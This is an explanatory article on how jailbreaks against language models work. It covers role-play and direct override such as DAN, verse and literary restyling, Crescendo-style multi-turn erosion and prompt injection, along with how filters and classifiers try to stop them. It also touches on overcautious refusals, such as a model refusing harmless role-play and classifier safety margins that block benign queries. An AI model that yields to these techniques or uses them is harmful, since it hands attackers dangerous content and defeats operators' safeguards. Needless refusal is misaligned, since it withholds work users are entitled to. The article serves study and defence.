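# How jailbreak techniques combine, and why defences built from known attacks fall behind

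## Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

A jailbreak is an input or a whole conversation that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. Most of the models involved are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with malware or weapons, and usually add further checks around the model. Users have found many ways past these safeguards, from blunt orders to ignore the rules to text that a filter misclassifies. Many defences work by recognising known techniques, so they may not keep up with new ones.

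As a harmless example, suppose a shop runs a chatbot to answer customers' questions, and the owner does not allow it to grant discounts. The model's developer has trained it to respect this rule, as developers train general models to decline requests for malware. When a customer asks for thirty per cent off a kettle, the chatbot politely refuses. If the customer then finds a wording that makes it issue the discount, they have jailbroken it.

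### Who attacks, and through what

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker starts from a request that the model would refuse, transforms it, and sends the result. A judge, human or automatic, then compares the reply with the original request rather than the transformed one, and the jailbreak succeeds only if the reply fulfils the original. If a customer disguises the demand for a discount as a request for a poem about a cheap kettle, and the chatbot writes the poem but grants no discount, the jailbreak has failed.

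People still disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots as proof of getting useful information on explosives and other sensitive topics from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and give meaningful help.

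Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in who the attacker is. Suppose the shop's chatbot reads customer reviews before it answers, and someone has planted a line in a review telling it to offer every visitor the lowest price. When a visitor then asks about kettles, the attacker is the person who wrote the review, who may never have opened the chat. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks by what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker only needs to be able to send messages, while an injector needs control over a document or web page that the model will read. Injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind decades of attacks on databases.

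These terms are not always used this way. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, follow the security organisation OWASP in treating jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection, and NIST itself uses "direct" prompt injection for cases where a user's own message overrides the operator's instructions. Reserving "prompt injection" for planted content is more useful to a defender. The shop can ban a customer who keeps attacking its chatbot, but banning a visitor who happened to trigger a poisoned review would not stop whoever planted it.

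An attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the model's training before the chatbot goes into service. For example, the attacker might add examples that teach the model to grant a discount whenever a message contains a certain nonsense word. The terms overlap here too. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), another survey, lists backdoors among jailbreak methods that act at the training stage, and NIST notes that a backdoor phrase can work as a jailbreak for any request. A backdoor is distinct in requiring access to the training data or the model itself, so a customer cannot plant one just by sending messages.

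### One message through a deployed system

Anthropic lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring as safeguards for Fable 5. Safety training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as allowed or blocked. Luo and Han distinguish six stages at which a defence can act, including some that rewrite the user's message or revise the reply. A simpler arrangement is enough for the shop: an input filter, the trained model, an output filter and a later review of the logs.

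Say the customer asks what the kettle would cost in a sale, and whether the shop could honour that price today.

The input filter receives this message before the model does. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the filter gives the message a score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. The filter has to predict from the question alone whether the answer will break the rule, and this question could come from a bargain hunter or from someone who only wants to know when the sale starts.

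The model comes next, with more context than either filter. It has the owner's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents the system has fetched. But it has to be helpful and enforce the rule at the same time, using text that the customer partly wrote. It also has no access to the customer's other chats unless someone has built that in.

Suppose the customer's message works and the model replies that the £40 kettle costs £28 today. An output filter that receives only this reply has no evidence that the price is wrong or that the customer was trying to get a discount. McKenzie and colleagues still withheld the user's message from their output filter. This was sensible, because a message crafted to fool the input filter might also fool an output filter that received it. But it means the output filter can miss a bad reply that looks ordinary without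 the message. Anthropic found attackers exploiting this weakness in an early classifier system by getting the model to use innocent names for the things it was describing.

Whoever reviews the logs sees the widest range of activity. Forty rewordings of one question from a single account stand out in a week's records, as does a sudden run of £28 kettles. Log review can lead to a closed account or a repair, but it happens after the kettles have gone and cannot take back an answer.

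How much both filters block also depends on the thresholds the shop sets. A strict threshold stops more bargain hunters, but it also stops the customer who only wanted the date of the sale. Blocking a harmless request like this is called a false positive. McKenzie and colleagues tuned all the pipelines they compared to refuse 15% of a set of harmless queries. They call this rate impractically high for most uses and chose it to favour the defender.

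Anthropic accepts some false positives on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material of little danger. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing it would annoy users. Even a false-positive rate well below one per cent blocks many customers at a busy service. Anthropic reports that, after later updates, far fewer harmless biology questions trigger the classifier.

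### Pattern matching, from word lists to trained classifiers

Most filters work by pattern matching, which means they judge a text by its resemblance to known attacks. For example, a shop that wants to catch attempts to get money off could use a simple filter that blocks any message containing a listed word, such as "discount" or "voucher". A more sophisticated filter would be a classifier trained on thousands of example messages, some of them attempts to get money off and some of them innocent.

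The word list and the trained classifier both depend on material gathered or generated before the message arrived, and both can fail on a message that resembles none of it. The word list matches only specific words, so it misses the question about the sale price, which contains none of them, and blocks a customer who writes that the discount store next door has closed. The trained classifier has learned features that many examples share, so it may well catch "could you do it for less?" even if that sentence wasn't among those examples. Its mistakes are harder to foresee because nobody wrote down the rule it applies.

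Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how far such generalisation can reach. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points. The company then paid outsiders to break the system with their own attacks, who found one technique that worked across many queries. A word list would hardly have held up as well, so evidence against word lists does not automatically count against trained classifiers.

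These methods give very different results when researchers use them to score attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used three automatic judges to assess eight kinds of attack on three small open models. The judges decide whether an attack worked and do not guard a product, but they span much the same range of methods. The keyword judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. For requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, it reported success in 96.0% of cases. A larger language model, applying written criteria for how specific and convincing the answer was, reported 2.7%. The researchers looked at 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

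The classifier trained on human preferences gave the same attack a success rate of 62.7%, between the other two judges' figures. It gave an attack built on nested fiction a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave it 37.3%. So the classifier differed from the other two judges in more than strictness. The study has no human labels for each reply, so it cannot show which judge was right about the second attack.

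### How to count a success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can be calculated per attempt or per request. Suppose someone asks the shop's chatbot for a forbidden discount on each of ten products, and tries each request ten times. The chatbot grants the discount once for each of eight products and never for the other two. That makes 8 successes in 100 attempts, or 8% per attempt. If a request counts as broken when any of its ten tries works, the same results give 80%, because eight of the ten requests were broken.

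If all eight successes had been on the kettle request, the rate per attempt would still be 8%, but the rate per request would be 10%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates generally give the share of goals that attackers reached, although the name sounds like the share of attacks that worked. They also found that papers often leave the definition unclear.

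If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in ninety attempts is about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to criticise a 2023 comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack had 392 replies per request and needed only one to succeed, while the second had a single reply. Even with a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

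Luo and Han supply real figures for plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak applied, on 100 forbidden goals. A request counts as broken if any attempt within the budget worked:

| Attempts allowed per request | Vicuna | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 22% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 26% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 27% | 11% | 9% |

Repeated tries alone almost always get past the safeguards of Vicuna, an early open model with weak ones, but they raise the success rate against the two commercial models by only a few percentage points. None of the four models is current, but the difference matters for interpreting any test. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time when allowed eighty tries, that is strong evidence that the attack itself is effective when the target is Claude Sonnet 4, and almost none when the target is Vicuna.

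The simple formula can also overstate how much repeated attempts help. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded against that model, since superseded, 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The most likely reason they were lower is that some targets were easy to compromise while others almost always resisted.

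Repeated attempts also have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hundred stored tries per request were practically one try, because the disguised text never varied and the model's settings made its replies nearly identical. Each reply was genuine, so reading them would not have exposed the fault.

Errors by the judge distort the figure further. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge grades 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge overcounts one system's failures and undercounts the other's, the first appears to fail 60% of the time and the second 46%. A poorly chosen list of requests can also distort the figure. They examined ten "forbidden" political requests from one widely used set and found that answering only one of them would clearly break the provider's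 policy.

Even a sound success rate per request doesn't show whether the same technique produced all the successes. Some studies count a request as broken if any of several variants succeeds, so a score of 80% may reflect a different wording that happened to work for each request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. NIST separates this from transferability, which means that an attack found on one model also works on others. *Redeploying Fable 5* distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unblock some specific harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which get no further than the safety margin. This distinction also feeds into the severity ratings Anthropic has proposed. Universal jailbreaks worry the company most because an attacker who has one need not start afresh with every request.

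## Direct override and role-play

In a direct override, the user tells the model to disregard its instructions. A customer at the kettle shop might say that the owner's discount rule no longer applies and that the chatbot should now take thirty per cent off. In role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character without limits, such as a market trader who never turns down an offer. Unlike an override, which openly challenges the rule, role-play leaves it in place and invites the chatbot to act as someone who doesn't have to follow it.

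Real prompts often combine direct override with role-play. The best-known family, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, asks ChatGPT to play a character called DAN and repeatedly insists that DAN doesn't have to obey OpenAI's rules. The character does little more than disguise the override. Later variants add explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions and a false claim that ChatGPT has a special mode for developers. Other role-play prompts never mention rules. A user may simply set up a story, sometimes as the start of a longer conversation.

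### Two proposed causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails against such prompts. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would go against much of what the model has learned. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some requests that it has not learned to refuse.

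Suppose a shop's chatbot has been trained to refuse requests for discounts. A customer might get one by asking it to play a market trader, stay in character and end every haggle with a firm price. Training also rewards the chatbot for following harmless instructions such as staying in character, and in the stories it learned from, a trader who has haggled for a paragraph usually names a price rather than refusing. These pressures compete with the discount rule. Another customer might ask for the discount in a limerick. If the safety training contained only plain requests, the chatbot may understand the limerick and still not apply the rule. A request written in cipher can work for the same reason.

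The two problems need different remedies. More varied training examples can narrow a mismatch between a model's abilities and its safety training. Wei and colleagues argue that neither more data nor a bigger model will remove the competition between objectives, because the training process itself trades safety off against the other aims. They add that bigger models may widen the mismatch if their abilities grow faster than their safety training.

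Their evidence came from small, controlled changes to prompts. GPT-4 answered 7 of 32 harmful requests when told to begin its reply with words that a refusal was unlikely to follow, 2 when told to begin with a neutral greeting, and 1 when given no jailbreak. These numbers are small, and the researchers could not look inside the commercial models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

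Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, wrapped both in role-play and compared the internal states they produced in open models. Even when the role-play succeeded, the states at the point where the model read the request still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones. That separation had weakened by the point where the answer begins. When the researchers edited the later states to reverse some of the changes that role-play had caused, the models began refusing again.

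So role-play worked on these models by weakening the link between detecting harm and refusing, not by making a harmful request look harmless. Competing objectives would predict this, but safety training that had never covered role-play might produce the same result. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested every combination of the persona, the scenario and the task rules. A part that had little effect alone could have a large effect alongside the others, which makes it hard to single out one part for a defender to ban.

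### The prompts of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long superseded. They took 32 requests from the developers' own red-teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's consent, and labelled the replies by hand. One popular role-play prompt from a prompt-sharing site worked for 31 of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 24 on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3.

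Every role-play attack failed against Claude v1.3, and Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But under the same role-play prompts, the model also refused a harmless control question whose answer was a unicorn. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the researchers' other attacks worked. Anthropic seems to have blocked role-play, including some harmless uses of it, while other formats could still get the same forbidden material.

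Wei and colleagues designed most of their attacks themselves, while *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied what ordinary users were sharing. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, identified mostly by labels from the platforms' users. The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording.

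About nine in ten of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts, and these groups circulated for 42 days on average. The eleven larger groups lasted 208 days on average, and the one with the original DAN prompt lasted 276, from January to October 2023. These figures measure how long people kept sharing versions of a prompt, which is not quite the same as how long it worked. They may also miss some private use, since some Discord users asked others not to post prompts publicly for fear of detection. Nearly four-fifths of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days.

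Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven large groups, combining each prompt with 390 questions from areas that OpenAI's policy restricted. They repeated each combination five times, for 107,250 attempts per model. The table shows the share of attempts that got an answer from three successive versions of GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
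|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the model readily answered many of the "forbidden" questions, especially those about political lobbying. The effect of the jailbreak prompts is clearer for questions about illegal activity, which the March version answered 5.3% of the time without a jailbreak and 51.7% with one.

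### What the fixes left open

By November, GPT-3.5 was much less likely to answer a question accompanied by a typical jailbreak prompt than one asked plainly. It refused to add one and one when the sum came with an old jailbreak prompt. It still answered plain questions about as often as before, so OpenAI had apparently found a way to recognise the prompts without making the model stricter about the questions inside them. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard, but they could not tell from their tests whether it was further training or a separate filter.

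Whatever the fix was, it depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. Paraphrases and typing errors raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, which is still well below the March figure. The fix was therefore useful against people who copied prompts from a website, but much weaker against anyone willing to reword them.

Developers have also trained models to handle the conflict behind direct override, rather than particular phrasings of it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) describes a method called the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from third parties. If a customer declares the discount rule void, the model should still follow the shop's owner. But a request for a story about a market trader doesn't openly contradict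 the owner, so the model may not apply the ranking.

Writing a request as a poem doesn't contradict the owner either. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each of 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark as a poem with the same aim. They sent both versions once to each of 25 models from nine providers. The models gave unsafe replies to 8.1% of the prose requests and 43.1% of the poems. A separate set of 20 handmade poems got unsafe replies 62% of the time.

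The effect of verse varied widely between providers, so the word "universal" in the study's title fits some models much better than others. The rate for DeepSeek's models rose from 9.9% in prose to 72.0% in verse, and for Google's from 8.9% to 65.8%, but OpenAI's rose only from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. For one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, verse lowered the rate from 2.3% to 0.6%. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smaller versions resisted verse better than the larger ones. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may not understand the request in a poem, which would partly explain its resistance.

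Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and people checked a sample. A reply counted as unsafe if it complied with a harmful request, even without giving usable instructions, so some of the successes may have been of little use to an attacker. However, the same judges scored the replies to the prose requests, so a lenient definition of success is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

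In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested poetic devices one at a time on a single open model, Qwen3-14B. Adding rhyme to 30 prose requests turned seven refusals into unsafe answers. In all seven, making the request rhyme had also replaced words that usually prompt a refusal, and this substitution mattered more than the rhyme. Putting explicit terms back into the poems, and taking them out of the prose, also changed the results. No single poetic device was necessary or sufficient to get past a refusal. The model could easily tell verse from prose, so confusion about the form does not explain the unsafe answers. Its refusals seem to have depended partly on familiar vocabulary.

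Changing the style of a harmful request still made newer models much more likely to comply. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer releases have since replaced. It rewrote harmful requests in five literary and scholarly styles and added an interpretation task to each, so that both of Wei's proposed causes could operate. Direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and restyled ones about 55%. Results again varied widely between models, with restyled requests succeeding 9.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30.2% on GPT-5.4 and 73.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

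The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the judges' instructions showed them only the model's reply and told them to mark it unsafe whenever they were unsure. Judges would probably be unsure more often about a long interpretation of an obscure text than about a plain refusal, which would inflate the restyled rate in particular. Even so, a model that looks nearly perfect on direct requests can clearly be much weaker on the same requests in an unfamiliar style.

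Shida and colleagues make the broader claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards replies that score well, cannot be expected to cover combinations of known tricks. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that had been through instruction-hierarchy training and had learned to reason about whether a request is safe before answering. They used 70 prompts in seven categories of harm and three known tricks, one of which was an expert persona. One trick alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three together succeeded 71.4% of the time.

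This is weak support for such a general claim. The two percentages match one category out of seven and five out of seven, so the whole increase may amount to four more categories. Adding the persona to the strongest pair of elements changed nothing. The comparison also doesn't test two of the three elements alone, and one of those may have caused most of the increase. Shida and colleagues attribute the result to overload, in which the model has too much to process to keep its priorities in order, but they did not measure anything inside the model that would confirm this. Their experiment does show that one safety-trained model failed on a combination of elements after mostly resisting one of them alone. The verse studies are much better evidence that refusals generalise poorly, because they cover dozens of models and compare each request with its plain version.

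### When dark fiction is a disguise

Training models to refuse sinister stories would also block many novelists. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts are close in meaning to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character, and warn that this makes the two hard to separate. The theme and format of a request are therefore poor guides to whether it disguises a harmful one.

It is more useful to ask what a reply would still provide without the story. Two people might ask the shop's chatbot for a story about an assistant who secretly passes voucher codes to friends. One wants to read about the assistant's guilt and the manager's growing suspicion, and any invented code will do. The other insists that the code must work at the checkout today, so that story would provide a real discount. *SoK* makes the same distinction in its definition of a successful jailbreak.

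The hardest requests come from writers who sincerely want technical accuracy. A working method is as useful to a thief as to a novelist, whatever the writer intends, and the model usually can't check who is asking. It can still write a menacing scene and leave the method vague. This will frustrate some honest writers, but they lose much less than they would if the model refused to touch the subject. If the user then drops the characters and asks whether the method would really work, the model has a good reason to stop.

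An overcautious model can agree to write a grim scene and still spoil it, and a count of refusals may not show this. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models come close to perfect scores on the classic tests for needless refusals. But *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) lists unrequested moral lessons and the softening of intense emotion among the faults of AI co-writers.

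A refusal also does not prove that the model detected the hidden request. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) report in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* that harmful requests hidden in fiction succeeded 71.3% of the time across 26 models, and that even the models that resisted rarely identified the hidden content. Some of them may have refused only because the request was unusual, in which case they could also refuse harmless stories.

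Ideally, a model would stay in character while declining the harmful part of a request. This may be possible, because experiments on models' internal states suggest that persona and refusal are partly separate. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), strengthening a model's internal refusal signal still left persona attacks succeeding 38.0% of the time. Also suppressing the persona signal reduced this to 17.5%, while suppressing the persona signal alone left it at 79.5%. Both changes were needed in models that do not use the transformer design behind most chatbots, but the two signals were related differently in the transformers tested.

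In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model began to supply unethical advice. When the researchers limited how far its internal state could move away from its usual assistant character, the model still accepted the role, but it refused the unethical requests or steered the user towards legal alternatives.

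## Gradual erosion over many turns

Role-play and verse can work in a single message, but in multi-turn erosion the user leads the model to a forbidden result through a series of messages that each look acceptable. At the kettle shop, a customer might first ask how the shop sets its sale prices and, after a few more polite messages, get a written quotation for £28 without ever asking for a discount.

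Studies of "multi-turn attacks" often group erosion with other methods that can spread over several messages, such as task splitting, in which the user collects innocent pieces and puts them together elsewhere. Suppose the owner forbids the chatbot to reveal what the shop pays for its kettles. A customer could ask for the price in one chat and the usual profit margin in another, then calculate the cost at home. Neither chat contains enough information to work out the forbidden figure.

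An attacker can also build up a context that makes a request seem ordinary in a single message. For example, a customer could paste in three pages of friendly haggling and ask the chatbot for the next line. Gradual erosion builds the context over many turns, and the model writes much of it.

Retrying means sending the same request until chance variation in the model's replies produces one that complies. Earlier attempts don't make later ones more likely to work.

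These methods call for different defences. A limit on attempts will hamper someone who keeps retrying, but erosion may need only five messages. A filter that reads the whole conversation may catch erosion, but it can't catch a task split between two accounts.

### How Crescendo works

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced Crescendo, the best-known erosion method, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with a general question about a topic, then repeatedly asks the model to take its previous answer a little further. Because the model has already described the subject, the attacker can refer to it as "that" or "it" and never has to describe the forbidden result. No single message reveals the intent, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect.

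In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) demonstrate this with swearing. They asked a model for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of one particular swear word, then for a paragraph using it. The full sequence succeeded 99.9% of the time. Success fell to 17.3% when they skipped the opening question, and to below 1% when they kept the whole sequence but named the word in the last request instead of writing "it".

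The last result suggests that much of the effect came from omitting the word, which the user could do only because the conversation had already supplied it. Sorokoletova and colleagues found something similar with verse, where refusals depended partly on familiar vocabulary.

Russinovich and Salem compare Crescendo to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. They argue that the effect is cumulative. In one test they removed the sentence that had pushed the model most towards the target, and the success rate stayed high.

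Crescendo was first tested by hand on 15 tasks, in areas such as misinformation, hate speech and illegal activities. It worked on most of the tasks for every model tested, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. An automated version then used GPT-4 to write each message in response to the last reply and to change course after a refusal. On 50 requests from a standard set, it succeeded at least once on 49 requests with GPT-4 and on all 50 with Gemini Pro. The average success rates across attempts were lower, at 56.2% for GPT-4 and 82.6% for Gemini Pro.

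Crescendo's closest rival on GPT-4 was many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a single long message with invented examples of a model complying. It succeeded on 43 requests. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the figures are only of historical interest. A defence from the same period, adding an ethical reminder to each prompt, reduced success on some tasks, but Crescendo still often worked when it had more turns.

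### Five messages below the threshold

Suppose the shop sets its input filter to block any message that scores 0.5 or more. A customer sends five messages, with these invented scores:

| Message | What the customer asks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the shop set its sale prices? | 0.05 |
| 2 | How big were the reductions in the last sale? | 0.10 |
| 3 | What would the £40 kettle cost with that reduction? | 0.20 |
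| 4 | Could you write that price up as a quotation? | 0.25 |
| 5 | Could you add my name and today's date? | 0.10 |

No message scores more than half the threshold. The fifth, which completes the discount, scores no higher than the second, because many customers want a name and date on a document. Together, the five messages result in the shop quoting a named customer £28 for a £40 kettle, so a filter that scored the whole conversation might give it 0.9.

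The shop can't get the same result by combining the separate scores. Suppose it treats each score as an independent chance that the message is an attempt. The chance of at least one attempt is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90), or about 0.54, which is just enough to block the conversation. But the same rule also blocks a customer who sends fourteen messages that each score a harmless 0.05, because 1 − 0.95^14 is about 0.51. The combined score rises with the number of messages, whatever the customer wants, so the filter has to read the conversation as a whole to do better.

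Rereading the whole conversation whenever a message arrives takes more computation. A filter that does this processes 15 messages over a five-message chat and 1,275 over a fifty-message chat. It can save some of this work by storing its earlier calculations. A long chat may also exceed what a small classifier can take in. If the filter reads only the last ten messages, the opening steps of a slow attack will eventually be excluded.

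Innocent conversations also drift. A customer saving up for the next sale might ask how big the reductions usually are, work out what the kettle would cost, and want the figure in a dated note for the household budget. That conversation differs from the attack mainly in whether the note reads as a promise from the shop, so a strict filter could easily block both. Classifiers that read both sides of an exchange have this problem too.

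Access to the conversation history doesn't guarantee better detection. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that five automated multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 58.3% of the time on average with no added defence. Two detectors designed to track risk across a conversation reduced this only to 50.2% and 54.2%. Three ordinary guard models, which classify each message and each reply separately, reduced it to between 40.4% and 48.1%. One likely reason is that a successful attack has to produce a forbidden reply, which a good output filter can recognise without knowing what led up to it. The detectors also differ in size and training, so the comparison doesn't show that the history was useless.

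### What the history does to the model

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, measured the effect of conversation history. They had GPT-5 generate 1,500 scripts of five messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each script opened with general questions and ended with a harmful request under a pretext. They sent each final request to seven models twice, once after the other four messages and once alone. An automatic judge, which agreed with human labels 98% of the time, decided which attempts succeeded.

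| Model | Illegal activities, alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
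| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The conversation history raised the success rate by about 32 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on illegal activities, but these were the largest increases in the study. For offensive content, the OpenAI models answered most of the final requests even without the history, and it lowered the success rate for two of them. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted almost every attack. The scripts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adjusted to each refusal might have done better.

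Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a defence they call pretext stripping, in which the safety system checks the last message again without the conversation before it. For GPT-4o Mini and illegal activities, this could in principle bring the rate back down to about 0.7%. The defence depends on the last message stating the harmful request outright, as theirs did. The kettle customer's last message asks only for a name and a date, so it looks even more innocent without the history. Stripping the pretext and reading the whole conversation catch different attacks, and a system may need both.

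Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect inside the model in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They used two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One had standard safety training, and the other also had circuit breakers, extra training meant to interrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier tests by the developers of circuit breakers, unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers and 64.2% against the standard one.

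The researchers trained a small classifier on single prompts and their replies to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by the model's internal states. It was more than 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind. They then took the final answer from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and gave it to the models with varying amounts of the conversation before it. As they included more turns, the classifier generally marked less of the answer as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came when they added one earlier exchange.

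Under role-play, the models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied still registered a request as harmful when they processed it, but failed later. Crescendo seems to weaken the signal of harm itself. The comparison is loose, because Chowdhury's team measured the model's response to the request, while Bullwinkel's team, in its study of Crescendo, measured the model's response to the answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted each conversation into a single user message, so that the model's earlier answers appeared as text from the user. The model's internal states were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. This counts against a literal reading of the foot-in-the-door comparison, because if Crescendo relied on the model staying consistent with its own earlier answers, it should have mattered who wrote them. When the researchers hid those answers from the model, the signal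 of harm grew stronger in some conversations and barely changed in others, so the content of the answers matters at least some of the time. An attacker still usually needs the model to write the answers, because someone who could write them unaided would have less need of a jailbreak.

The sample of five conversations is small. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may have detected some other difference between single prompts and long conversations rather than harm.

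In *SafeDialBench (2025)*, a benchmark of multi-turn dialogues, safety scores hold steady for three or four turns and then drop sharply. The drop looks like a tipping point, but it may partly reflect where test writers place the harmful request.

### Skilled people and automated attackers

In 2024 the data company Scale AI asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defences through an ordinary chat window. Li, Han and colleagues report the results in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The defences, which all protected Llama 3 8B, were circuit breakers; Cygnet, a closed system that, like circuit breakers, alters the model's internal activity; latent adversarial training, which trains the model while disturbing its internal states; and DeRTa, which teaches the model to refuse even partway through an answer.

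Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 harmful requests. Each person had 30 minutes and could send any number of messages. Human reviewers checked the claimed successes, and GPT-4o then checked the ones they approved. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated single-turn attacks and counted a request as successful if any of the six worked.

People succeeded on 51.7% of the requests against circuit breakers, compared with 8.3% for the automated attacks combined. Excluding Cygnet, the gap was widest for latent adversarial training, at 75.4% compared with 10.0%, and narrowest for DeRTa, at 87.9% compared with 68.3%. People succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, whose developers had reported 0% for every automated attack they tried. Cygnet therefore looked stronger than circuit breakers in automated tests but weaker against people. Successful attacks took 13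 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

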